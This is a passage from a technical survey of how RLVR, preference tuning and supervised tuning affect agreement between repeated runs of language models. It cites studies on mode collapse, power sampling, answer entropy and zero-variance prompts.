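$$p < \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{m}}$$

Below this starting success rate, training makes success less predictable, and above it training makes success more predictable. For m = 9 the boundary is 0.25:

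| Success rate before | Success rate after | Success–failure disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.095 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The model in the top row gets six times as many answers right, but two of its runs are more than four times as likely to differ in whether they succeed.

More training eventually removes this unpredictability. Developers sometimes replace the reference model with the latest version and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β/k, so each round multiplies the odds of success by m again. At m = 9, a success rate of 0.05 rises to 0.32, then 0.81, then 0.97. Success–failure disagreement rises from 0.095 to 0.44, then falls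 to 0.31 and 0.05. On a hard task, the model therefore passes through an unpredictable stage between reliable failure and reliable success, and it remains unpredictable if training stops during that stage.

Disagreement over answers can fall while disagreement over success rises. Suppose a question has one right answer and 19 wrong ones, each with a probability of 0.05. Two runs then give different answers 95% of the time. With m = 9, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.32 and that of each wrong answer falls to 0.036. Disagreement over answers drops from 0.95 to 0.87, while disagreement over success rises from 0.095 to 0.44, as in the table. If all the failures had instead given the same wrong answer, the two measures would coincide and both would rise to 0.44, so a model that usually makes the same mistake becomes less consistent by both measures as it begins to correct it.

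Results on hard mathematics problems are consistent with this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and sampled 16 responses to each of 120 AIME problems before and after training. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the number of problems the model solved at least once rose from 36 to 48. The number of distinct openings (the first 300 characters of a response) fell from 15.6 per problem to 3.2, and the trained model began almost every response with "Alright, I have this problem". But the number of distinct final answers per problem only fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

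### When several answers are right

The formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so it preserves their relative odds. Suppose a question has two right answers, A with probability 0.3 and B with 0.2, and a wrong answer with 0.5. As m grows, the probability of the wrong answer approaches 0, and those of A and B approach 0.6 and 0.4. Disagreement falls from 0.62 toward 0.48 but no lower, because A and B earn the same reward. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong outputs removed.

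Trained policies often narrow further than this. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a bandit, which is a repeated one-step choice among fixed options. In theirs, several options earn a reward of 1 and one earns nothing. They proved that without a KL penalty, and with small enough updates, both GRPO and the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE end up choosing a single good option every time. Once one good option becomes more likely by chance, the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Because chance influences which option the policy settles on, two copies of a model could settle on different right answers.

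An equation from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that chance isn't even necessary. With the ordinary policy gradient and infinitely small steps, the log-ratio of two answers i and j changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

In the example with A and B, the average reward is 0.5, so both right answers have an advantage of +0.5. The rate is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so A's lead over B grows even though both earn the same reward, and it grows faster as it gets larger.

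Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable regardless of regularisation or the choice of algorithm. The equation covers only the reward term, and a KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its original value. Dang and colleagues proved that if REINFORCE with such a penalty converges, the good options end up in their original proportions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a small simulation with two separate regions of rewarded actions, and GRPO kept both regions at every non-zero penalty strength they tried.

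But a penalty may not be enough when the model can't represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman demonstrated this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model produces a correct sequence 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token to choose the third. The easiest way for it to produce a correct sequence is to repeat one token throughout.

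As Dymetman weakened the penalty, the policy concentrated its probability on fewer sequences. At 1/β = 5, three sequences had 97% of the probability: all zeros, all ones and all twos. At 1/β = 10, all zeros alone had 97%. Entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04 with the weakest penalty, compared with about 2.0 nats for the filtered model. The same pattern appeared with eight different random base models. Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when optimisation started with a weak penalty, though it collapsed much less when optimisation started from a solution found with a stronger penalty. The example is tiny, and Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction.

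The collapse affects decisions only if the correct outputs lead to different decisions, such as asking a customer for details or looking up the account. In that case, it makes the decisions more repeatable than the formula predicts.

### Other departures from the formula

The formula also preserves the relative odds of wrong answers, but the equation by Sinha and colleagues does not. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Both wrong answers have an advantage of −0.5, so the log-ratio of the first to the second changes at a rate of −0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15. The more common mistake shrinks faster, which spreads the remaining errors more evenly. The model's errors are therefore less alike than the formula suggests.

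The formula also assumes that training can find the right answer, however rare it is. But GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. With groups of 16, this happens 44% of the time at a success rate of 0.05 and 98% of the time at 0.001. Accuracy on very hard questions therefore improves much more slowly than a fixed m implies, and the model may keep failing them consistently.

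Finally, the formula treats every question separately, and under it no success rate ever falls. In practice one set of parameters serves all questions, so learning from some of them changes the answers to others. Dang and colleagues followed Gemma-2-2B as it learned to imitate worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and sampled 100 responses per test question. Average accuracy rose, but the success rates on individual questions gathered near 0 and near 1. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, though the consequence for repeatability is the same in either case:

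$$\text{average outcome variance} = \bar p\,(1-\bar p) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here p̄ is the average success rate and Var(p) is the variance of success rates across questions. For a given average, the more success rates vary across questions, the less outcomes vary between runs on the same question. Gemma's outcomes became more repeatable partly because it settled on wrong answers to some questions.

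### Is training the same as lowering the temperature?

Lowering the temperature also concentrates a distribution, without training. If reinforcement learning did nothing more, developers could get its benefits by sampling from the base model at a lower temperature.

The clearest comparison is with the power distribution, which raises the probability π₀(y) of each whole response y to a power α above 1 and rescales the results. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that this distribution solves the same KL-regularised problem as RLVR, but with a different reward. If the reward r is β(α − 1) log π₀(y), then exp(r/β) equals π₀(y) to the power α − 1, and multiplying by π₀(y) gives π₀(y) to the power α. Sharpening therefore replaces RLVR's reward for correctness with one that increases with the response's probability under π₀.

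The difference is greatest on hard questions. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, each reached by a single response, the two methods give these success rates:

| Success rate before | After correctness training, m = 9 | After sharpening, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Sharpening lowers disagreement in every row except the third, where the two answers are equally likely. In the top two rows, the wrong answer is already the more likely one, so sharpening makes the model give it more consistently.

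*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Suppose a response starts with token a with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of 100 equally likely ways, all leading to the same answer. With probability 0.4 it starts with token b and has only one continuation, which leads to a different answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the model chooses a 69% of the time. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probability of each whole response and renormalizes, so it chooses b 98% of the time, because each response that starts with a has a probability of only 0.006. Sharpening whole responses can therefore change which answer is most likely when the original favorite's probability is spread over many responses.

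Both methods improve accuracy on problems the model can often solve. Talwar and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, where ordinary sampling scored 39.0%. A temperature of 0.25 raised this to 63.1%, and an approximate form of power sampling raised it to 70.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding scores were much closer, at 28.6%, 31.4% and 31.9%. They also found that approximate samplers don't reach the power distribution and instead behave like a search for likely text. A method that kept only the most likely partial responses at regular intervals scored 70.0% on MATH500.

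Training a model to favor likely responses more faithfully can be harmful. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same base model to match the power distribution, its responses became uselessly short. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, which gives short responses an advantage. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) saw the same failure in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, where they compared two rewards using the same reinforcement-learning method. When they rewarded likely responses, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.5% on MATH500 with early stopping but only 19.6% by the end of training. It finished at 66.9% when they rewarded correct answers instead. On harder competition problems, a stronger 4-billion-parameter model did worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling, and training on correctness gave better results than every form of sharpening.

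Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500 for three pairs of base and trained models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the improvement came mainly from more reliably solving problems that ordinary sampling could also solve. Over eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. On AIME, power sampling had no consistent advantage over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

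They then compared the base and trained models' most likely next tokens at each step of generation. If these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The trained model's influence is larger than its 4% share suggests, because each of its tokens affects everything the base model generates afterwards.

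Part of the effect came from the first word, since forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. To test whether the later replacements helped merely by making the model commit to a choice, the researchers kept this opening and used the base model's own most likely token at each point of disagreement. Accuracy rose only to 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from choosing different tokens, which sharpening the base model's distribution at those positions would not have done. The combined method kept most of the accuracy gain with less narrowing, producing 8.8 distinct final answers per 16 responses compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

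## Does preference tuning make a model's choices more uniform?

Preference tuning usually makes a model's choices more uniform, provided the prompt stays exactly the same. Tuned models repeat one answer much more often than their base models do, even on questions of opinion or chance that have no right answer. In theory, a reward for correctness alone would not cause this, because it preserves the relative odds of equally good answers. The repeated answer often depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options, so near-unanimous runs don't always reflect a stable preference. Researchers still disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from preference data and how much from earlier supervised training.

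### Opinion surveys before 2025

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They read the probability of each option from the model's next-token distribution instead of sampling many runs. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a 2022 model tuned on human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. At that probability, two runs that each answer with a single letter would differ less than 2% of the time. People are far more divided on such questions, even within one political party.

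Not every tuned model changed this much. The researchers also scored how closely each model's answers matched those of political moderates, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.705, compared with 0.792 for davinci, an older OpenAI base model. AI21's tuned j1-grande-v2-beta scored 0.804, almost the same as j1-grande at 0.810. These comparisons are rough because davinci is not the direct base of text-davinci-003 and j1-grande may also have had some tuning.

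Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave text-davinci-003 the questions from 14 psychology studies, with about 1,000 runs per study at temperature 1. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs. For example, in all 1,030 runs it answered that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people was wrong, whereas 17% of the people in a large replication project found it permissible. The model still gave the same answer in every run when the prompt described a respondent of random age, race and religion.

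The model was less consistent when the choice was to divert the trolley instead. In that case, 36% of runs approved and 64% did not, a self-disagreement of 0.46. The study had no base model for comparison, so it can't show that tuning caused the unanimity.

### Base and tuned versions of one model

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) directly compared three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They called each model 200 times on each of five tasks, such as flipping a fair coin or outputting A 70% of the time and B 30%. They scored each model by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and requested probabilities. A model that always outputs A in the 70/30 task scores 0.30.

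The average distance rose after tuning from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were also poor samplers, and the tuned Llama did better than its base model on the 70/30 task.

A large distance doesn't always mean repetition, since a model that spreads its answers too evenly also scores badly. Two games in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) measure repetition more directly. In both, the model plays against an opponent who knows its probabilities. In hide-and-seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places, and the opponent looks in the most likely one. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays the move that beats the model's most likely move. The opponent's win rate therefore estimates the average probability of the model's most likely choice.

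The table gives these win rates for versions of Llama-3.1. The Tülu 3 recipe has three stages, each starting from the result of the previous one. Llama-Instruct is Meta's own tuned version.

| Opponent's win rate (%) | Uniform play | Base | Tülu 3, supervised | Tülu 3, plus DPO | Tülu 3, plus reinforcement learning | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 14.3 | 33.1 | 59.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 56.5 |
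| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 14.3 | 24.5 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 33.3 | 47.9 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | 33.3 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 67.1 |

Every model tuned on preferences was more predictable than its base, and the difference was much larger in hide-and-seek. West and Potts also asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but only slightly, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing tendency.

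Within a single run, by contrast, the tuned models repeated themselves too rarely. Their lists of ten random integers usually contained no repetitions, while a truly random list most often contains three.

The prompts in these tasks ask for randomness, so repetition is an error. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, by contrast tested questions with right answers, from the science and mathematics part of the MMLU benchmark. They drew 200 samples per model at temperature 0.6. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 27.8 points for the base Llama-3-70B and 16.4 for the tuned version. These figures must be averages of the deviations on individual questions, since the score on a whole test varies far less.

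The two versions were almost equally accurate at this temperature, at 78.0% and 78.5%, so higher accuracy does not explain why the tuned model was more repeatable. Its success rates on individual questions must have moved towards 0 and 1, which means it also repeated its mistakes more reliably. For Llama-3.1-8B, the deviation fell only from 36.4 to 31.5, while accuracy rose from 54% to 63%.

### The same question with the options reordered

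Some choices that look consistent under one prompt reverse under another. When Park, Schoenegger and Zhu asked text-davinci-003 for its political orientation, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". When they reversed the order of the options, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". The model almost always picked the last option in both orders. Two runs disagree about 1% of the time if they use the same order, but about half the time if the order is chosen at random for each run.

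The reversal did not fully carry over to the rest of the survey, where the "liberal" runs still rated moral concerns more like human conservatives than like human liberals. A question about a company chairman produced a similar reversal. In the original order, 99.2% of runs gave the chairman the highest degree of praise for a helpful side effect, while in the reverse order 96.3% gave no praise.

Another question offered a 1% chance of kissing a favourite film star or a 1% chance of 50 dollars. All 520 runs chose the kiss when it was listed first, but only 54% did when the money was listed first. The unanimous result made a weak preference look absolute, which can happen whenever a forced choice doesn't allow indifference as an answer. When both prizes were certain, all runs chose the kiss in either order. Six of the nine near-unanimous answers held up when the order was reversed, by the researchers'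 standard that at least 90% of runs still agree.

Jang and colleagues found the same dependence in OpenAI's much newer GPT-4o. They asked the model to answer five-option opinion questions as a person of a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. They repeated this 50 times for each of 100 combinations of person and question, and in 57% of combinations all 50 answers were identical. Such consistency would be reasonable for one individual, but simulating a survey requires the spread of answers among everyone who fits the description.

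They then varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description in the prompt, which raised answer entropy by 0.417 nats from roughly 0.15. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.069 nats, and changing the spacing, punctuation and opening words added 0.003. Rephrasing alone also raised answer entropy on open-ended survey questions, by an average of 0.98 nats across four smaller tuned models.

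Graham and colleagues found the opposite, but they asked mostly factual questions and did not reorder any options when they varied the framing. At least for opinion questions, repeating one prompt can make a model's answers seem far more consistent than they are.

### Uniform text and uniform decisions

Much of the research on preference tuning measures variety in a model's text rather than in its decisions. In an early example, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised tuning on example summaries and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were more alike in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but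 only slightly.

Unlike the other two measures, the third did not change meaningfully with RLHF. It counts how often sentences from two summaries contradict each other and how often one implies the other, so it is the closest of the three to a test of conflicting conclusions. Summaries of one post leave little room for contradiction, so this is weak evidence about decisions, but it shows that text can become more uniform without a measurable change in logical agreement. The researchers also saw no meaningful difference in early tests on general instructions, where they suspected that long outputs had interfered with the measures.

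Yang and colleagues measure narrowing with the branching factor, an estimate of how many plausible next tokens the model has at each step. It equals *e* raised to the average token entropy. Across tasks such as news and story writing, tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the start of a response, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to token entropy falling from 2.5 nats to 0.18.

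They consider the branching factor a strong predictor of how much answers vary between runs, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had the same branching factor of 1.23 on the MMLU questions but standard deviations of 27.1 and 14.3 points. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3-70B also had very different standard deviations, though their branching factors were similar, at 1.31 and 1.28.

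Even for prose, the amount of narrowing depends on how researchers group the responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled what each response compared time to and found that two clusters do not describe the data. The original paper used the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. They objected that this was too easy to exceed, because any two answers to the same prompt have something in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter baseline.

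### Annotators who prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the preference data. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may favour the more typical of two equally good responses, which the paper calls typicality bias. The researchers tested for this bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

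If the reward includes such a bias, it equals the response's true quality plus α log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the base model. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, the last factor is constant, which leaves the power distribution with an exponent of 1 + α/β. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With made-up values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08, and self-disagreement falls from 0.48 to 0.15. The measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

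More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward reproduces what annotators like.

Typicality bias fits the finding that tuned models exaggerate the base model's preference for 7, but other results fit it less well. A stronger KL penalty means a larger β, which should move the exponent towards 1 and restore variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI's early tuned models moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans, which sharpening also can't explain. Those groups resemble the annotators OpenAI described, which suggests that the annotators' views shaped the answers as well.

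### The share of supervised tuning

Before preference tuning, developers usually train the base model to imitate example responses. This supervised tuning can narrow a model's choices without any preference data. Mistral says it tuned its 7B model with supervised tuning and no RLHF, yet Jang and colleagues measured a larger increase in distance for that model than for Llama, which had undergone preference tuning.

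They also followed OLMo-2, whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after the final stage of RLVR. Supervised tuning and DPO contributed about equally, with 41% and 44% of the total increase. Additional training does not by itself increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of further tokens, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for that base model.

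Results from West and Potts's games are mixed. In hide-and-seek, supervised tuning caused the largest rise in predictability at both model sizes. In rock-paper-scissors, supervised tuning had little effect, and DPO caused the largest rise.

Yang and colleagues found that whether supervised tuning or DPO lowers the branching factor more can change with model size. On story writing, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor of OLMo-2 7B by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate training pipeline, supervised tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs avoided part of the drop that followed supervised tuning.

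In other results, supervised tuning plays a smaller role in reducing diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After tuning, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the dataset.

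The supervised training examples may explain some of the conflict. In the instruction tests by Kirk and colleagues, the supervised model was trained on responses written by text-davinci-003. A model that imitates a preference-tuned model's output can inherit its narrowness, so the supervised stage may pass on the effects of the other model's preference tuning. The published checkpoints show at which stage the narrowing appeared, but because each stage builds on the one before, they don't show what DPO alone would do to a base model.

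### The chat format

Tuned models normally receive their prompts in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) attributes part of the loss of diversity to this template. Most comparisons can't separate the template's effect from the effect of tuning, because researchers give the tuned model its template and the base model plain text. West and Potts used a format suited to each model, as did Yang and colleagues.

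An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a few words from a tuned model can be enough to narrow the range of text a base model is likely to produce. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write responses, but whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next tokens) then dropped quickly. Tuning may therefore work partly by training the model to open with stock phrases such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few likely continuations. However, the experiment measured token entropy, so it doesn't show that the base model's decisions also became more uniform.

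Jang and colleagues separated the effect of the weights from that of the prompt format. They kept the prompt the same and added increasing amounts of the difference between the tuned and base models' parameters to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95. Changing the weights alone is therefore enough to make choices more uniform. The format may also contribute, because adding the full difference increased the distance by 0.26, compared with 0.34 in their ordinary comparison of the same two models.

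## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning reduce disagreement between runs?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually reduces disagreement between runs in mathematics. Three research teams have grouped runs by final answer, and all three found lower answer entropy after RLVR, even in two models whose token entropy rose. But on questions that a model almost never solved before training, the runs mostly agree more often on a wrong answer. Results for agents that search for information are mixed, and in one experiment training made single attempts slightly less reliable.

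### Final answers before and after training

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, before and after RLVR training on mathematics problems. They sampled 256 responses per question from each version, grouped the responses by final answer, and calculated the entropy over the groups. Average answer entropy fell after training for both models and at every level of difficulty, measured by how many of the base model's 256 responses were correct.

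This includes questions that the base model rarely or never solved, and training hardly helped with those. On the training set, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by only 0.5 points on questions the base model had never solved, compared with 36.6 points on questions it had solved 65 to 128 times. Nearly all answers to the hardest questions were still wrong after training, so lower entropy on these questions means that more runs gave the same wrong answer.

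A few hard questions seemed to get harder after training. The 1.5B base model solved 18 of the test questions between one and four times in 256 runs. After training, 11 of these stayed in that range, four rose above it and three were never solved. Kim and colleagues suggest that, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong, easier questions determine the direction of the update, which may remove the model's small chance of solving the hard ones. The three losses are weak evidence for this, because a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 would show no successes in 256 runs 37% of the time.

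The smaller model's trained version received each question in a chat format, while its base version received the bare question, so the format may account for some of the drop in its answer entropy. Answer entropy also fell for the 3B model, whose two versions both received the bare question.

Majority voting over the same runs corrects scattered errors, but not errors that most runs share. The last column of the table shows the gain from voting over 256 runs divided by the error rate of a single run.

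| Model and questions | Single-run accuracy, before → after (%) | Majority-vote accuracy, before → after (%) | Share of errors that voting removes, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, training set | 64.0 → 80.9 | 76.8 → 82.1 | 36 → 6 |
| 1.5B, test set | 60.6 → 74.2 | 72.0 → 80.8 | 29 → 26 |
| 3B, training set | 59.3 → 67.9 | 80.9 → 82.2 | 53 → 45 |
| 3B, test set | 54.9 → 63.6 | 76.5 → 79.5 | 48 → 44 |

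On test questions, training reduced both the errors that a majority vote across runs can fix and those it can't, and it reduced the fixable ones somewhat faster. The change was much larger on the smaller model's training questions, where voting removed more than a third of the errors before training and almost none afterwards, so the remaining errors were mostly on questions that most runs got wrong.

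### Answers can converge while token entropy rises

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured both token entropy and answer entropy. They sampled 32 responses per question on five mathematics benchmarks at temperature 0.6, and counted unfinished answers as a separate category. Each row of the table compares a model trained by RLVR with the model it started from, averaged over the benchmarks. The "DeepSeek" models are small models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

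| Trained model (starting model) | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B (DeepSeek-1.5B) | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B (DeepSeek-7B) | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B (DeepSeek-7B) | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
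| AceReason-14B (DeepSeek-14B) | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
| DAPO-32B (Qwen2.5-32B) | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark, but token entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO-32B. Both training recipes use separate upper and lower clipping thresholds, which can keep token entropy from collapsing. The two models' answers still converged, so runs can agree more without a collapse in token entropy. A simpler explanation is the gain in accuracy, since runs that solve a problem correctly all give the same answer.

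DAPO-32B's reasoning also became much more varied, even though its runs reached fewer different answers. The product of its average token entropy and average response length rose from about 260 nats to about 1,450. For ProRL, the same product fell from about 4,600 nats to about 3,400 because its responses became shorter.

Token entropy also does not rank trained models by how much their runs agree. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same model. Skywork ended with lower token entropy, but its answer entropy was slightly higher than AceReason's on all five benchmarks.

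Runs still disagree a good deal after training. ProRL's answer entropy averaged 0.66 nats, close to that of an even choice between two answers. It was highest on AIME 2024, at 1.24 nats, equivalent to about 3.5 equally likely answers.

### Prompts on which every run gets the same result

Training itself produces a measure of disagreement. When the responses in a GRPO group are all right or all wrong, their rewards have no variance, and researchers call the prompt a zero-variance prompt. For a success rate p and a group of G responses, its probability is

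$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A prompt has zero variance when its sampled responses all succeed or all fail. With two responses, the probability of this is exactly 1 minus the self-disagreement, which is the probability that one succeeds and the other fails. With eight responses, the probability of zero variance is 0.8% at a success rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. A high share of zero-variance prompts therefore means that runs rarely differ in whether they succeed.

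Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, with eight runs of the model per problem, and tracked how often all eight were right or all eight were wrong. All eight were right on almost no problems at the start, on more than half after 50 steps, and on about 75% later in training. All eight were wrong on about 5% at step 250, which leaves roughly 20% of problems with mixed results. In a mixed group, between 7 and 16 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain one success and one failure, so two runs on a random training problem differed in success only about 5% to 11% of the time.

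These figures have two limits as a measure of agreement. Eight wrong responses may give eight different answers. Also, some of the rise in groups where every response is right may come from problems where every response had been wrong, so the runs already had the same outcome.

Xu and colleagues also compared consistency before and after reinforcement learning, using a subset of MATH500. They tested OpenMath-Reasoning-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. The first model answered 81.5% of the problems correctly in all eight responses, and the second answered 88.5%, although their accuracy differed by only 2.3 points. This share is an estimate of pass^8. When the problems were chained in pairs, so that the answer to the first supplied a number needed in the second, the share rose from 41.4% to 60.0% and accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Pass^8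 should change more than accuracy, because one wrong response out of eight is enough to fail a problem. Still, for a user who needs every run to succeed, the improvement was about three times as large as the gain in accuracy suggests.

Once runs on a prompt agree, the model learns little more from that prompt. The DAPO method therefore uses dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts and discards those whose runs all earn the same reward. Xu and colleagues estimate that only about 3,000 of their 12,000 problems were still useful late in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) demonstrates the effect with 190 problems, each of which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly in all 512 runs or in none. When the researchers trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The reward can't correct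 a consistent mistake if no run finds the right answer.

However, when all eight answers in a group are wrong, that agreement is often temporary. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts on which a model improved slowly, and every one produced a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, at least once across five training runs. These prompts averaged 2.14 steps with a mixed group per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. In experiments with Qwen models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that prompts with wording more predictable to the model sooner reached groups in which every answer was right.

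### The pass@k dispute

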